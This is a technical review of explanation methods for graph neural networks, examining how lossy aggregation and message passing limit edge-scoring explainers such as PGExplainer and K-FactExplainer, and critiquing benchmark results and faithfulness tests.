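Even an explainer without access to the graph may have enough information if it receives all the node embeddings. The one-b star has three embeddings and the two-b star has four, including two copies of the b-leaf's embedding, so the explainer can count the b-leaves. An explainer such as PGExplainer, which scores each edge separately using only the embeddings at its ends, cannot count them.

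### How often embeddings match

Kemper and colleagues found that the Weisfeiler-Leman test separates nearly all the graphs in common benchmarks. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) also covers benchmarks in which each instance is a node with its surroundings, which is closer to what an explainer must distinguish. In two citation networks of this kind, one round of the test separates all the non-isomorphic instances, and three rounds are enough to separate all or almost all of them in every benchmark.

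Exact duplicates are more common, but they don't cause this problem. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) finds that only 19 and 42 per cent of the graphs in two IMDB datasets are unique. Each of the others is isomorphic to another graph in its dataset, so the network gives the same output for both whenever corresponding parts are deleted, and the same explanation is correct for both.

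Random graphs also tend to have few collisions. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) cites a proof that two rounds give every node of a random $n$-node graph its own colour with probability above $1 - n^{-1/7}$. This bound is only 37 per cent for 25 nodes and 86 per cent for a million, although the true probability may be higher. Molecules are also more regular than random graphs, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* gives molecular properties that depend on counting rings as a case where the limits of the test matter.

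Rich features make collisions less likely. In *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), the nodes have masses, positions and velocities, and two halos (clumps of dark matter) rarely share a feature vector. The difficult cases for the test then matter little in practice.

All of this applies to networks as powerful as the test, which separates the two stars in one round. Max aggregation never separates them. Continuous features may not help, because the max of 5 and 3 is the same as the max of 5 alone.

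Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz conclude from their experiments with fixed aggregation that one-to-one aggregation alone is unlikely to bring practical improvements on current benchmarks. That conclusion concerns predicting labels. Max aggregation also solves the star task perfectly, even though it doesn't preserve the number of b-edges.

### Information that is hard to use

Embeddings can also contain the evidence in a form that an explainer cannot use. Suppose a sum-based network's embedding contains the number $n$ of b-leaves, and an explainer has to determine whether deleting a single edge would flip the prediction. The answer is no (0) for $n = 0$, yes (1) for $n = 1$ and no (0) for $n = 2$. If the three cases are equally common, the best linear prediction from $n$ is the constant 1/3, which explains none of the variance even though $n$ determines the answer. The simple nonlinear function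 $n - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n - 1)$ gives the correct answer in all three cases.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this difference precise by defining the information in $X$ about $Y$ as how much access to $X$ improves the best prediction of $Y$ within a permitted family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$. This is mutual information when the predictors are unrestricted. Under suitable restrictions, it becomes $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is 0 for the linear predictor above.

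Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing, such as decrypting a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is compatible with the data processing inequality because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A simple explainer may therefore do better with lossy embeddings than with the raw graph, even though the raw graph contains all the information in the embeddings.

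A more powerful explainer might instead infer features that the network does not use. Partly for this reason, *Do graph neural network states contain graph properties?* (2024) prefers to test embeddings with linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a graph property from an embedding. For the stars, the network only checks whether $n$ is at least 1, but recovering the exact $n$ would still be legitimate because the correct leave-one-out and Shapley scores depend on it.

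### TreeX and what an embedding stands for

*TREEX* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a node embedding as the code for a rooted subtree. The subtree starts with the node, then branches to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on for as many steps as the network has layers. A node appears again each time a path returns to it.

Embeddings are a perfect rooted tree representation if two nodes have the same embedding exactly when their subtrees are isomorphic. Embeddings provably have this property if the features are countable and the aggregate and combine steps are both one-to-one. Even then, the embedding does not determine the subgraph. For example, if all nodes have the same features, a node in a six-node ring has the same embedding as a node in one of two separate triangles.

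TreeX uses the embeddings to find recurring structures:

1. Within each graph, group the final node embeddings by similarity.
2. For each group, keep the edges that occur in the largest number of its members' subtrees. These edges form a local concept, and the group's average embedding becomes its code.
3. Group the local concepts of all graphs by their codes, and pick the concept nearest the centre of each group to represent it as a global concept.
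4. For each class, learn weights for the global concepts so that the network's classifier, given their weighted sum, outputs that class.

To explain one graph, TreeX matches the graph's local concepts to the global ones. It takes the edges from the input graph but uses embeddings to decide which structures count as the same. In a one-layer max-based network, the centres of the two stars have the same embedding, and each centre's subtree covers its whole star. If each centre forms its own group, TreeX obtains two different local concepts with identical codes and has to merge them into one global concept.

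Lu and colleagues recognise this risk in an appendix on weaker networks. They state that an embedding represents the distribution of node types in the subtree if the aggregator is a mean, and the set of node types if it is a max. This is right for one layer but not for several. The two-step neighbourhoods in the earlier example, with {{a, a}} and {{b, b}} in one graph and {{a, b}} twice in the other, share the same distribution and set of node types. Yet a two-layer network that uses a mean or a max can separate them with a suitable nonlinear function between its layers.

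The proposed fix is to extend each local concept's code with a second code computed from its graph, for instance by the Weisfeiler-Leman test. The second code would separate the two stars because it uses information from the graph that the embeddings lack.

The experiments compare TreeX with five explainers on BA-2Motifs, Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset whose labels depend on combinations of motifs. Accuracy is the share of graphs for which the explanation leads to the network's original prediction. TreeX scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for every class. On one class of NCI1 it scored 1.00, against 0.68 for EiG-Search, the next best, and 0.07 for SubgraphX. TreeX took 0.08 seconds per graph on BA-2Motifs, while SubgraphX took 63.7. It also recovered the house and five-node cycle motifs on BA-2Motifs, and the NO₂ and NH₂ groups on Mutagenicity.

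The accuracy scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. TreeX learns the weights for each class specifically to produce that class, whereas the other explainers only select part of the graph. When Lu and colleagues applied the rule for the true class to graphs that the network had misclassified, it produced the true class in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and class. They present this as a way to diagnose errors, but it means that a rule often outputs its own class even when the network does not, so its agreement with the network's correct predictions is partly a result of how the weights are learned.

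These experiments used only GINs, which aggregate with a sum. The results therefore do not show how TreeX performs when mean or max aggregation gives different subtrees the same embedding, or whether the proposed fix works.

### GnnXemplar

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also groups nodes by their embeddings, but mostly tests networks with a lossy aggregator. It selects a few representative nodes, called exemplars, for each predicted class. A good exemplar is among the nearest neighbours, in embedding space, of many other nodes in the class. A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar and the nodes it represents, and revises the rule where it doesn't match the network's predictions.

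The rules agreed with the network's predictions on 78 to 93 per cent of test nodes across eight datasets. No competing explainer exceeded 56 per cent, and several could not run on the larger graphs. Seven of the networks were GCNs and one was a GAT, so none had a one-to-one aggregator.

The shared-embedding argument hardly applies to these scores. The language model receives the groups along with summaries of the nodes' features and neighbourhoods. A rule also only has to reproduce the predicted class, which is the same for any two nodes with the same final embedding. For example, the rule "has a neighbour of type b" would match the network's prediction for both stars without distinguishing one b-edge from two.

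The rules can still show what a network has learned. In a dataset from a question-answering website, inactive users mostly have active neighbours, but the rule for inactive users described them as having mostly inactive neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues checked the network's predictions and found that it had labelled those neighbours inactive too, so the rule correctly described the network's mistake. They acknowledge that the embedding space alone does not show how features and graph structure interact inside the network.

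## Explainers that score edges from node embeddings

Shared embeddings cause the most trouble for explainers that score an edge from the embeddings of its two end nodes. Luo and colleagues built PGExplainer this way in 2020. Huang and colleagues use PGExplainer as their main example of an explainer harmed by lossy aggregation, and their method, K-FactExplainer, extends it.

The earlier GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction it explains. PGExplainer instead trains one small scoring network on many predictions of the same graph neural network, and can then score the edges of a new graph without further training.

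### How PGExplainer works

The weights of the graph neural network stay frozen throughout. Training the scoring network repeats these steps:

1. Run the frozen network on the graph and record the final embedding $z_i$ of every node.
2. For each edge, join the embeddings of its end nodes into one vector $[z_i; z_j]$. To explain the label of a node $v$, append its embedding too, giving $[z_i; z_j; z_v]$, because an edge may matter for one node's label and not for another's.
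3. Map this vector to a score $\omega_{ij}$ with the scoring network.
4. Turn each score into a random edge weight between 0 and 1.
5. Run the frozen network on the graph with these edge weights.
6. Adjust the scoring network so that the new prediction comes closer to the original one.

Step 4 is there because a hard choice between keeping and dropping an edge gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Luo and colleagues use a smooth substitute,

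$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the weight becomes 1 with probability $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$ and 0 otherwise. For a score of 2, this probability is 0.88. If the random draw is 0.5, the edge's weight is 0.60 at temperature 5 and 0.73 at temperature 2. Training starts at the first temperature and ends at the second, so the masks stay soft.

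The training loss compares the two predictions and adds two penalties:

$$-\sum_c P(c \mid G)\,\log P(c \mid \hat G) \;+\; \lambda_s \cdot \text{size} \;+\; \lambda_e \cdot \text{entropy}.$$

Here $G$ is the original graph, $\hat G$ is the masked one and $c$ runs over the classes. The size penalty discourages large explanations. The entropy penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, since a weight of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and a weight of 0.99 has only 0.08. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, PGExplainer does well without either penalty on every synthetic benchmark except BA-Community, where the entropy penalty is important.

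The explained networks have three layers of width 20, so the scoring network receives 40 numbers per edge when explaining graph labels and 60 when explaining node labels. For graph labels, the frozen network ends in a max readout. PGExplainer uses the node embeddings from before that step, so it avoids the readout's information loss.

PGExplainer takes time to train, but then produces each explanation quickly. The journal version, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues), reports 11 milliseconds per explanation on BA-Shapes, against 651 for GNNExplainer. Including training time, PGExplainer becomes faster than GNNExplainer after about eight explanations on BA-Shapes and about 107 on MUTAG.

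### What training can and cannot add

PGExplainer partly addresses the objection that embeddings do not determine how a network's output changes when edges are deleted. Step 5 runs the frozen network on thinned graphs, so the scoring network learns from those changes. But it can only learn a function from embeddings to scores, so two edges whose end nodes have matching embeddings get the same score, however long the training lasts.

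In the earlier example of two stars under max aggregation, one star has a single b-edge (an edge to a leaf of type b) and the other has two. The single b-edge is needed to preserve the prediction, so training raises its score. In the other star, either b-edge is enough to preserve the prediction, so the size penalty would favour dropping one. But all three b-edges share a score, so PGExplainer has to keep both edges in the second star.

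The scoring network also scores each edge separately, and Luo and colleagues assume that, given the scores, edges enter the explanation independently. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper considered this a strong assumption and asked which kinds of graph it suits. Luo and colleagues offer an optional penalty that encourages neighbouring edges to enter together, but they left it out of their main comparison. The independence assumption can therefore produce fragmented explanations even when the embeddings have lost no information.

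The graph-learning library DGL includes a version of PGExplainer whose training code detaches the masked graph's prediction from the gradient calculation. The prediction loss therefore has no influence on the scoring network, and only the size and entropy penalties train it. Anyone using this code as a baseline could mistake the effects of a programming error for a weakness of PGExplainer.

### TAGE, which explains embeddings without a task

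PGExplainer needs a separate scoring network for each prediction task. In *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) avoid this with TAGE, which explains the embeddings themselves. They split a model into a part that computes embeddings and a small classifier that turns embeddings into a label, and they train TAGE on the first part only.

Its score for an edge has nearly the same form as PGExplainer's:

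$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\left([z_i; z_j] \otimes \sigma(f(p))\right).$$

MLP is an ordinary neural network and $\otimes$ is entrywise multiplication. The vector $p$ specifies which dimensions of the embedding to explain, and the linear map $f$ expands it to the length of the joined embeddings. During training, $p$ is random, and the scoring network learns to pick a subgraph whose embedding is, in the chosen dimensions, more similar to that of its own graph than to those of other graphs. To explain a prediction after training, TAGE sets $p$ from the gradient of the predicted class's probability, keeping only the positive entries.

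Xie and colleagues measured how much the probability of the predicted class drops when they remove the part of the graph an explainer marks as important. On four molecular tasks, TAGE scored between 0.19 and 0.60, and a PGExplainer trained for the same task scored between 0.18 and 0.47. TAGE scored higher on all four, though scores varied widely between molecules. A PGExplainer trained for a different task usually scored close to 0. For a protein dataset with 121 tasks, they estimated a total time of 0.83 days for TAGE and 10.7 days for PGExplainer.

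TAGE's lead surprised them, because an explainer trained for one task should have an advantage on that task. They suspect that the classifier can give similar outputs for different embeddings, so matching the prediction gives the explainer weaker guidance than matching the embedding. The classifier would then be another function that is not one-to-one, but it is applied after the embeddings are computed, not in the aggregator.

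The comparison matters for Huang and colleagues' argument because TAGE and PGExplainer score edges from the same kind of endpoint embeddings. If two edges had identical endpoint embeddings, neither explainer could tell them apart. So if TAGE still does better, at least part of PGExplainer's shortfall comes from how it learns.

### Local explainers and several possible motifs

Huang and colleagues identify two sources of error in explainers like PGExplainer, locality and lossy aggregation. They have a theorem only for the first.

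An explainer is $r$-local if its decision to include a node $v$ depends only on the part of the graph within $r$ steps of $v$, and if the explanation keeps every edge between the nodes it selects. Huang and colleagues state that PGExplainer is $\ell$-local when the graph neural network has $\ell$ layers. This is only roughly right, because PGExplainer scores an edge from the embeddings at both ends. Its decision about a node can therefore depend on nodes $\ell + 1$ steps away, and it can keep two sides of a triangle while dropping the third. The argument depends on PGExplainer's reach being limited, which it is when the network predicts graph labels.

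Theorem 2 concerns graphs with a random background in which any of $s$ motifs can produce the label 1. Each motif $g_i$ is present with its own probability $p_i$, independently of the others, and the motifs lie more than $r$ steps apart. An explanation $G'$ should minimise

$$I(G; G') + \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}(Y, Y'),$$

where $Y'$ is the classifier's prediction from $G'$ and CE is the cross-entropy between the label and that prediction. This is the repaired version of the information bottleneck objective. The average number of edges in the explanation may not exceed the size of the largest motif. The theorem has three parts:

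- The best classifier outputs 1 exactly when at least one of the motifs is present.
- If $\alpha$ is large enough, no $r$-local explainer is optimal for this classifier.
- Some set of at most $s$ local explainers, together with a rule that picks one of them for each graph, is optimal.

Suppose there are two motifs, A and B, with six edges each, and the budget is six edges. When both are present, either one is enough to preserve the prediction, so an ideal explainer marks only one. A local explainer cannot do this reliably because it has no information about B when it scores A's edges, so it must treat A the same way whether or not B is present. If it marks every motif it finds, it marks twelve edges in a graph that contains both. An explainer that uses the whole graph can mark A if it is present and B otherwise.

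The proof has a gap because it relies on the budget to rule out marking every motif, but the budget limits only the average explanation size over all graphs, not the size of each explanation. If A and B each occur with probability 0.8, marking every motif takes 9.6 edges on average, which is over the budget. If each occurs with probability 0.3, it takes 3.6, which is within the budget. So for motifs of equal size, the proof works only if graphs contain more than one motif on average.

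The theorem's conclusion may still hold because of the first term of the objective. If each motif appears with probability 0.3, and we ignore motifs that arise by chance in the background, an explanation that marks both motifs contains 1.76 bits about the graph. An explanation that marks A when it is present and otherwise B contains 1.50 bits. Both preserve the prediction, so the local explainer would be worse only because its explanation is less concise.

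The AUC in Huang and colleagues' main comparison rewards the opposite behaviour because it counts the edges of every motif as positives. If a graph contains motifs A and B, an explainer that marks only A gets an AUC of 0.75, while one that marks both gets 1. A higher AUC on MUTAG, where either of two chemical groups can count as the motif, therefore does not support Theorem 2.

The paper's appendix contains a better test. Huang and colleagues built BA-4motifs, a dataset in which each of two labels has two possible motifs, and measured how much of the best-covered motif appears among the top-ranked edges. An explainer that spreads its top edges over two motifs therefore scores poorly. PGExplainer covered 43 per cent. K-FactExplainer covered 44 per cent with one scoring network, 62 per cent with two and 71 per cent with three, as expected from the theorem.

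### K-FactExplainer

K-FactExplainer turns the third part of the theorem into a method. It has $k$ scoring networks $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_k$, each like the one in PGExplainer. Another network, $\Psi_0$, receives the embeddings of all nodes joined together and outputs a weight $P(t)$ for each scoring network. The final probability of an edge is the weighted average

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} P(t)\, \Psi_t(z_i, z_j).$$

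In the example with two motifs, $\Psi_1$ could mark A, $\Psi_2$ could mark B, and $\Psi_0$ could choose between them. All the networks train together, using the same comparison of predictions as PGExplainer.

Huang and colleagues also give an upper bound on $k$, the number of scoring networks needed. It never has to exceed the number of motifs, provided the graph neural network has at least as many layers as the largest motif has steps from end to end. A house is two steps across and a six-node cycle is three, so a three-layer network meets the condition for both. By this bound, a task with a single motif needs no more than one scoring network.

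Yet K-FactExplainer did improve with larger $k$ on BA-Community, where the only motif is the house. Huang and colleagues attribute this to lossy aggregation, arguing that combining several weak explainers partly makes up for the lost information.

The formula above limits how far this can be true. If two edges in the same graph have end nodes with matching embeddings, every $\Psi_t$ gives them the same score. The weights $P(t)$ are the same for all edges of a graph, so their average scores also match, whatever the value of $k$. This also holds when explaining a node's label, because the same node embedding is appended to both inputs.

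The mixing network can help when matching edges lie in different graphs. In the two-star example, one scoring network could give b-edges a score of 1 and another a score of 1/2. The mixing network could count the b-leaves and pick the right scoring network for each star, which yields the correct Shapley values for both. This works only because the set of all node embeddings still contains the count.

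Larger $k$ could also help when the aggregator has preserved the evidence but the embeddings differ too little for one small scoring network to use it.

### The width experiment

To test their explanation, Huang and colleagues widened the hidden layers of the explained networks from 20 to 80. They reasoned that a wider network loses less information in aggregation, so a large $k$ should help less. The table gives the AUC on motif edges. Tree-Circles is their name for Tree-Cycles.

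| Scoring networks (k) | BA-Community, width 20 | BA-Community, width 80 | Tree-Circles, width 20 | Tree-Circles, width 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.758 | 0.871 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.899 | 0.779 | 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.772 | 0.871 |
| 5 | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.768 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.895 | 0.774 | 0.871 |
| 20 | 0.938 | 0.895 | 0.778 | 0.871 |
| 60 | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.778 | 0.870 |

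The results broadly fit the prediction, since scores rise with $k$ at width 20 but not at width 80. The evidence from Tree-Circles is weak, though. Its scores rise only between one and two scoring networks, and the rise of 0.02 is about as large as the standard deviation between runs at $k = 1$. The rise on BA-Community is five times as large and much clearer.

In this experiment, Huang and colleagues infer the embeddings' information loss from their width rather than measuring it. The inference is weak because each embedding's 20 single-precision numbers take up 640 bits, and 11 bits are enough to give each of BA-Community's 1,400 nodes a unique code. A trained network may use this capacity poorly, but checking this would require examining the embeddings, for instance by counting the motif and background edges whose end nodes have nearly identical embeddings.

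Extra width leaves many collisions in place. At any width, the mean of any number of identical vectors is that same vector, and if all node features are equal, message passing cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two triangles. Huang and colleagues' claim that there is no significant aggregation loss at width 80 is therefore an assumption. Their appendix proposes a control network in which each layer is wider than the last, but the reported test uses a single hidden width of 80, so every layer after the first maps 80 numbers to 80 numbers.

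With one scoring network, widening the encodings raised the AUC by 0.113 on Tree-Cycles but by only 0.043 on BA-Community. In theory, though, extra width should help most on BA-Community. Its node features are real numbers, so the encodings must be at least as wide as the largest neighbourhood to preserve everything, and some of its hubs probably have more than 20 neighbours. Width should matter less on Tree-Cycles, where nodes have few neighbours and no informative features (Luo and colleagues give every node the same vector of ones).

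Widening also changes the model being explained. The network of width 80 is newly trained and may rely on the motif to a different extent. If it relies on more of the motif, the AUC would rise even if the explainer were no better. The scoring network also changes, since its input for node labels grows from 60 to 240 numbers. Any of these changes could have produced the higher scores at $k = 1$.

A larger $k$ adds capacity. A scoring network with 60 inputs and PGExplainer's 64 hidden units has 3,969 parameters, and sixty such networks have about 238,000. Huang and colleagues do not report a control in which a single scoring network has as many parameters as the sixty combined.

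Two other possible explanations do not involve lost information. First, averaging many networks may protect against unlucky starting values. On BA-Community, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.047 at $k = 1$ to 0.011 at $k = 60$, and on MUTAG it fell from 0.119 to 0.010. Second, the mixing network may learn different scoring rules for different kinds of node. BA-Community would gain more from this than Tree-Cycles because it has eight classes and two sets of features, while Tree-Cycles has only two classes.

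The result in the last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with their account. On BA-Community, the narrow network with 60 scoring networks reaches 0.952, while the wide network stays at or below 0.899. If aggregation loss were what limited the explanations, repairing it in the narrow network should at best raise its score to the wide network's, since the wide network has hardly any loss. Something else must be raising the narrow network's score or lowering the wide network's.

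BA-Shapes, which is one half of BA-Community without the features, also has a single motif. In Huang and colleagues' runs, PGExplainer reached an AUC of 0.999 on it with a network of width 20, so the embeddings kept almost all the information the explainer needed to find the motif. The remark that explainers based on embeddings do worse than they could "even in single-motif tasks" therefore does not hold in general, at least when performance is measured by AUC.

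### Scores that do not agree

The size of K-FactExplainer's advantage depends on which numbers one uses. The table compares the AUC that Luo and colleagues reported for PGExplainer in 2020 with the results of Huang and colleagues in 2024. Tree-Grid is built like Tree-Cycles, but with three-by-three grids instead of cycles.

| Benchmark | PGExplainer, 2020 | PGExplainer, 2024 | K-FactExplainer, main comparison | K-FactExplainer, best over all k |
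|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-Community | 0.945 | 0.825 | 0.974 | 0.952 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.987 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.907 | 0.679 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.926 | 0.566 | 0.821 | 0.588 |
| MUTAG | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.915 | 0.915 |

The last two columns come from the same paper and should agree, but they are far apart on BA-2Motifs. In the main comparison, K-FactExplainer beats PGExplainer by 0.255, its largest lead on any benchmark. In the test that varies $k$ from 1 to 60, its lead is never more than 0.022. Huang and colleagues say they chose $k$ by hand for the main comparison, but no value of $k$ in the second test comes close to the main comparison's score of 0.821. BA-2Motifs has one motif per class, so the 0.255 lead would have been their strongest evidence outside tasks with several motifs. BA-Community has a smaller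 discrepancy of the same kind.

PGExplainer's scores on four of the six benchmarks are much lower in the K-FactExplainer paper than in the 2020 PGExplainer paper, although Dongsheng Luo is an author of both and both used three-layer networks of width 20. K-FactExplainer's scores are lower than PGExplainer's 2020 scores on Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-2Motifs.

If the 2020 result for Tree-Cycles is right, an explainer found the motif almost perfectly from embeddings of width 20, so embeddings of that width can hold nearly all the evidence the task needs. A score of 0.760 would then more likely result from how the explainer or that particular network was trained than from a limit set by the aggregator. If the 2020 result is wrong, this inference fails, but the benchmark is then too unstable to support conclusions about small differences between methods.

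One comparison within the 2024 results indicates how noisy they are. With $k = 1$, the mixing network has only one option, so K-FactExplainer reduces to PGExplainer and the two should score the same. They differ by 0.074 on MUTAG (0.769 against 0.843), 0.032 on Tree-Grid and 0.025 on BA-Community. The BA-Community difference is a quarter of the whole gain that the width experiment is meant to explain.

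Outside attempts to reproduce PGExplainer haven't settled the matter. A copy of the authors' code page, Lustrewilkin's *PGExplainer*, lists two reproduction reports and notes that one used different GCN models from the original. A NeurIPS reviewer had already complained that the paper's description was too unclear for straightforward replication.

### Later tests of PGExplainer

More recent comparisons suggest that PGExplainer has weaknesses with other causes. *LLMExplainer* (2024) uses a language model to guide an explainer's training. On the BA-Motif-Volume benchmark, this raised the AUC by 0.432, or 79 per cent, over PGExplainer, which implies an AUC of about 0.55 for PGExplainer and about 0.98 for the new method. The paper attributes the gap to a serious learning bias in PGExplainer, a fault in how its scoring network learns.

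*RAW-Explainer* (2025) tests explanations of predicted links in knowledge graphs, which store facts as edges between entities. On a graph of word relations, PGExplainer's explanations averaged 1.5 separate pieces at the smallest edge budget and 8.7 at the largest. The paper's method, whose objective rewards connected explanations, averaged about 1.4 pieces at both budgets. Scoring edges independently would produce such fragments even from perfect embeddings.

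On molecules, PGExplainer remains hard to beat when explanations are scored using the model's own output. *MPGE* (2026) compares a new explainer with PGExplainer on four datasets by comprehensiveness, which is how much removing the explanation weakens the prediction. The new explainer led by between 0.002 and 0.018, and its lead on MUTAG and Mutagenicity was indistinguishable from zero. None of these three comparisons varies the aggregator or measures what the embeddings have lost, so they don't show how much of PGExplainer's remaining error comes from aggregation.

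## When an embedding's evidence lies at other nodes

PGExplainer scores an edge from the embeddings of its two end nodes, and this score can mislead even if the network has lost no information. Message passing moves evidence between nodes, so an embedding can contain the decisive information without showing where it came from. A high score at a node does not necessarily mean that the node's own features mattered.

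### Mixing without loss

Suppose a graph has two nodes, u and v, joined by an edge, with the values 3 and 0. A layer that replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, excluding its own, gives u the value 0 and v the value 3. This swap loses no information, since a second swap restores the original values. But all the evidence from u now lies at v, so an explainer that looks for large embeddings will mark v even though the evidence came from u.

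Most layers keep part of a node's own value. If the new value is twice the node's own plus its neighbour's, (3, 0) becomes (6, 3). This step is also one-to-one, because

$$x_u = \frac{2h_u - h_v}{3}, \qquad x_v = \frac{2h_v - h_u}{3}.$$

But v's embedding of 3 could also have come from the values (1, 1), so we can't tell from that embedding alone whether v contributed anything. To trace the evidence, we need both embeddings and the layer's weights.

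A one-to-one aggregator prevents loss but does nothing against mixing, which usually increases with every layer.

### Explanations that only signal the label

In the extreme case, an explanation reveals the label but nothing about the evidence for it. Huang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the graph information bottleneck allows this. This is possible because the bottleneck penalises information about the graph, and a random draw that depends only on the label can contain less of this information than a real explanation.

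For example, suppose half of all graphs contain a house, in one of eight equally likely places. An explainer that marks the house where it is, and nothing in the other graphs, gives 2.5 bits of information about the graph. An explainer that draws a house in one of those places at random whenever the label is 1 gives only 1 bit. Both reveal the label completely, so the random house scores better on the objective, although it is in the wrong place seven times out of eight.

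Huang and colleagues' corrected objective, which runs the trained network on the explanation, penalises codes that the network cannot decode, but it does not stop every signal. A network that detects a house anywhere, and outputs class 0 for an empty graph, also gives the right label for the randomly placed house. In the example, the random house therefore still scores better by 1.5 bits. Excluding it requires a further constraint that the explanation be a subgraph of the input. Explainers that mask the input meet this constraint automatically.

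GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both mask the input. Huang and colleagues note that both already used the corrected objective, though they did so because it is easier to compute. Theorem 1 is therefore an objection to the theory behind these explainers more than to the explainers themselves.

### A code made of green and violet nodes

Neither safeguard works in a self-explaining network if the signal is a real part of the graph and the classifier learns to use it. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a counting task called RBGV. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones.

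Every graph contains the green and the violet node, so their presence is no evidence for either label. But a network can label every graph correctly with these two rules:

- The selector, which chooses the explanation, marks the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones. Otherwise it marks the violet node.
- The classifier, which receives only the explanation, outputs 0 for green and 1 for violet.

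The selector does all the counting, and the classifier only decodes the result. A user sees a green or violet node as the reason for the prediction, but no red or blue nodes.

This requires mixing information across nodes. Ordinary message passing would bring no information to a green node without neighbours, but the networks in these experiments also add a sum over the whole graph to every node's update, so the green node's embedding can contain both counts. Better aggregation does not prevent this. A network that could only take maxima could not compare the counts, so it could neither form this code nor solve the task.

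Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a code achieves the lowest possible expected loss in five self-explaining designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. They assume that every graph contains one uninformative node per class, that the selector's scores are all-or-nothing, and that the explanation is never empty.

The reason is SMGNN's loss, which adds two penalties to the prediction error: one on the average score and one on scores between 0 and 1. The code makes no prediction errors and has no intermediate scores. It marks one node out of $|V|$, so its total loss is $\lambda/|V|$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty on the average score. No non-empty explanation can have a lower loss. In a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, an explanation that guarantees the answer, whichever other nodes one adds back, needs at least 20 red nodes, so its loss is at least 20 times as large.

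The selector and the classifier could also swap the roles of green and violet without changing the loss, so two equally good networks can give opposite explanations for the same graph.

A second theorem covers larger patterns that need not occur in every graph. If uninformative patterns are available for each class and are no larger than the true motif, marking them gives a training loss no higher than marking the motif does. Both theorems show only that such solutions exist, and training may still produce a better explanation.

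### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Common faithfulness tests can approve the code. If one removes the green node from the explanation, the classifier no longer has a usable input and its prediction becomes uncertain, so a necessity test counts the node as necessary. A simple sufficiency test runs the whole network on the green node alone. That graph has no red and no blue nodes, so the selector marks green again and the output is still 0. The test therefore counts the green node as sufficient. (It does catch the violet node, because the output changes from 1 to 0.)

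Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST, which keeps the explanation $R$ and tries different selections from the rest of the graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

Here $f$ is the whole network, including the selector, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. If any $G'$ changes the prediction, the explanation has omitted something the prediction depends on. For the green node, deleting all the red nodes and keeping one blue node changes the output to 1.

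When EST includes every $G'$, it accepts all prime implicant explanations, which are the minimal subgraphs that keep the prediction no matter what is added back. It rejects any explanation that does not preserve the prediction by itself. The theorem also states that EST rejects explanations that are merely the smallest to preserve the prediction, but the proof excludes those that are also prime implicants.

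There are far too many subgraphs to try, so the experiments use 50 random ones. Each keeps about half of the nodes outside the explanation and then about half of the remaining edges. An explanation fails if any of the 50 changes the prediction or makes it very uncertain.

This sampling misses many bad explanations. With 30 red and 20 blue nodes, a random half contains more blue nodes than red ones about 6 per cent of the time, so 50 attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the green node. With 40 red and 10 blue nodes, the chance over 50 attempts is about 1 in 7,000, although the explanation is just as wrong.

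### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues also trained self-explaining networks with their usual losses, choosing settings that favour small explanations. MNISTsp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of small image patches. SST2P turns short texts into graphs of words and adds an isolated comma and full stop to each graph. DIR is a design that keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The last column describes individual training runs from the paper.

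| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red node or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | the violet node for class 0, one blue node for class 1 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | the green and violet nodes for class 0, nothing for class 1 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
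| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | single atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | single atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole graph |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation for one class, often stop words for the other |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |

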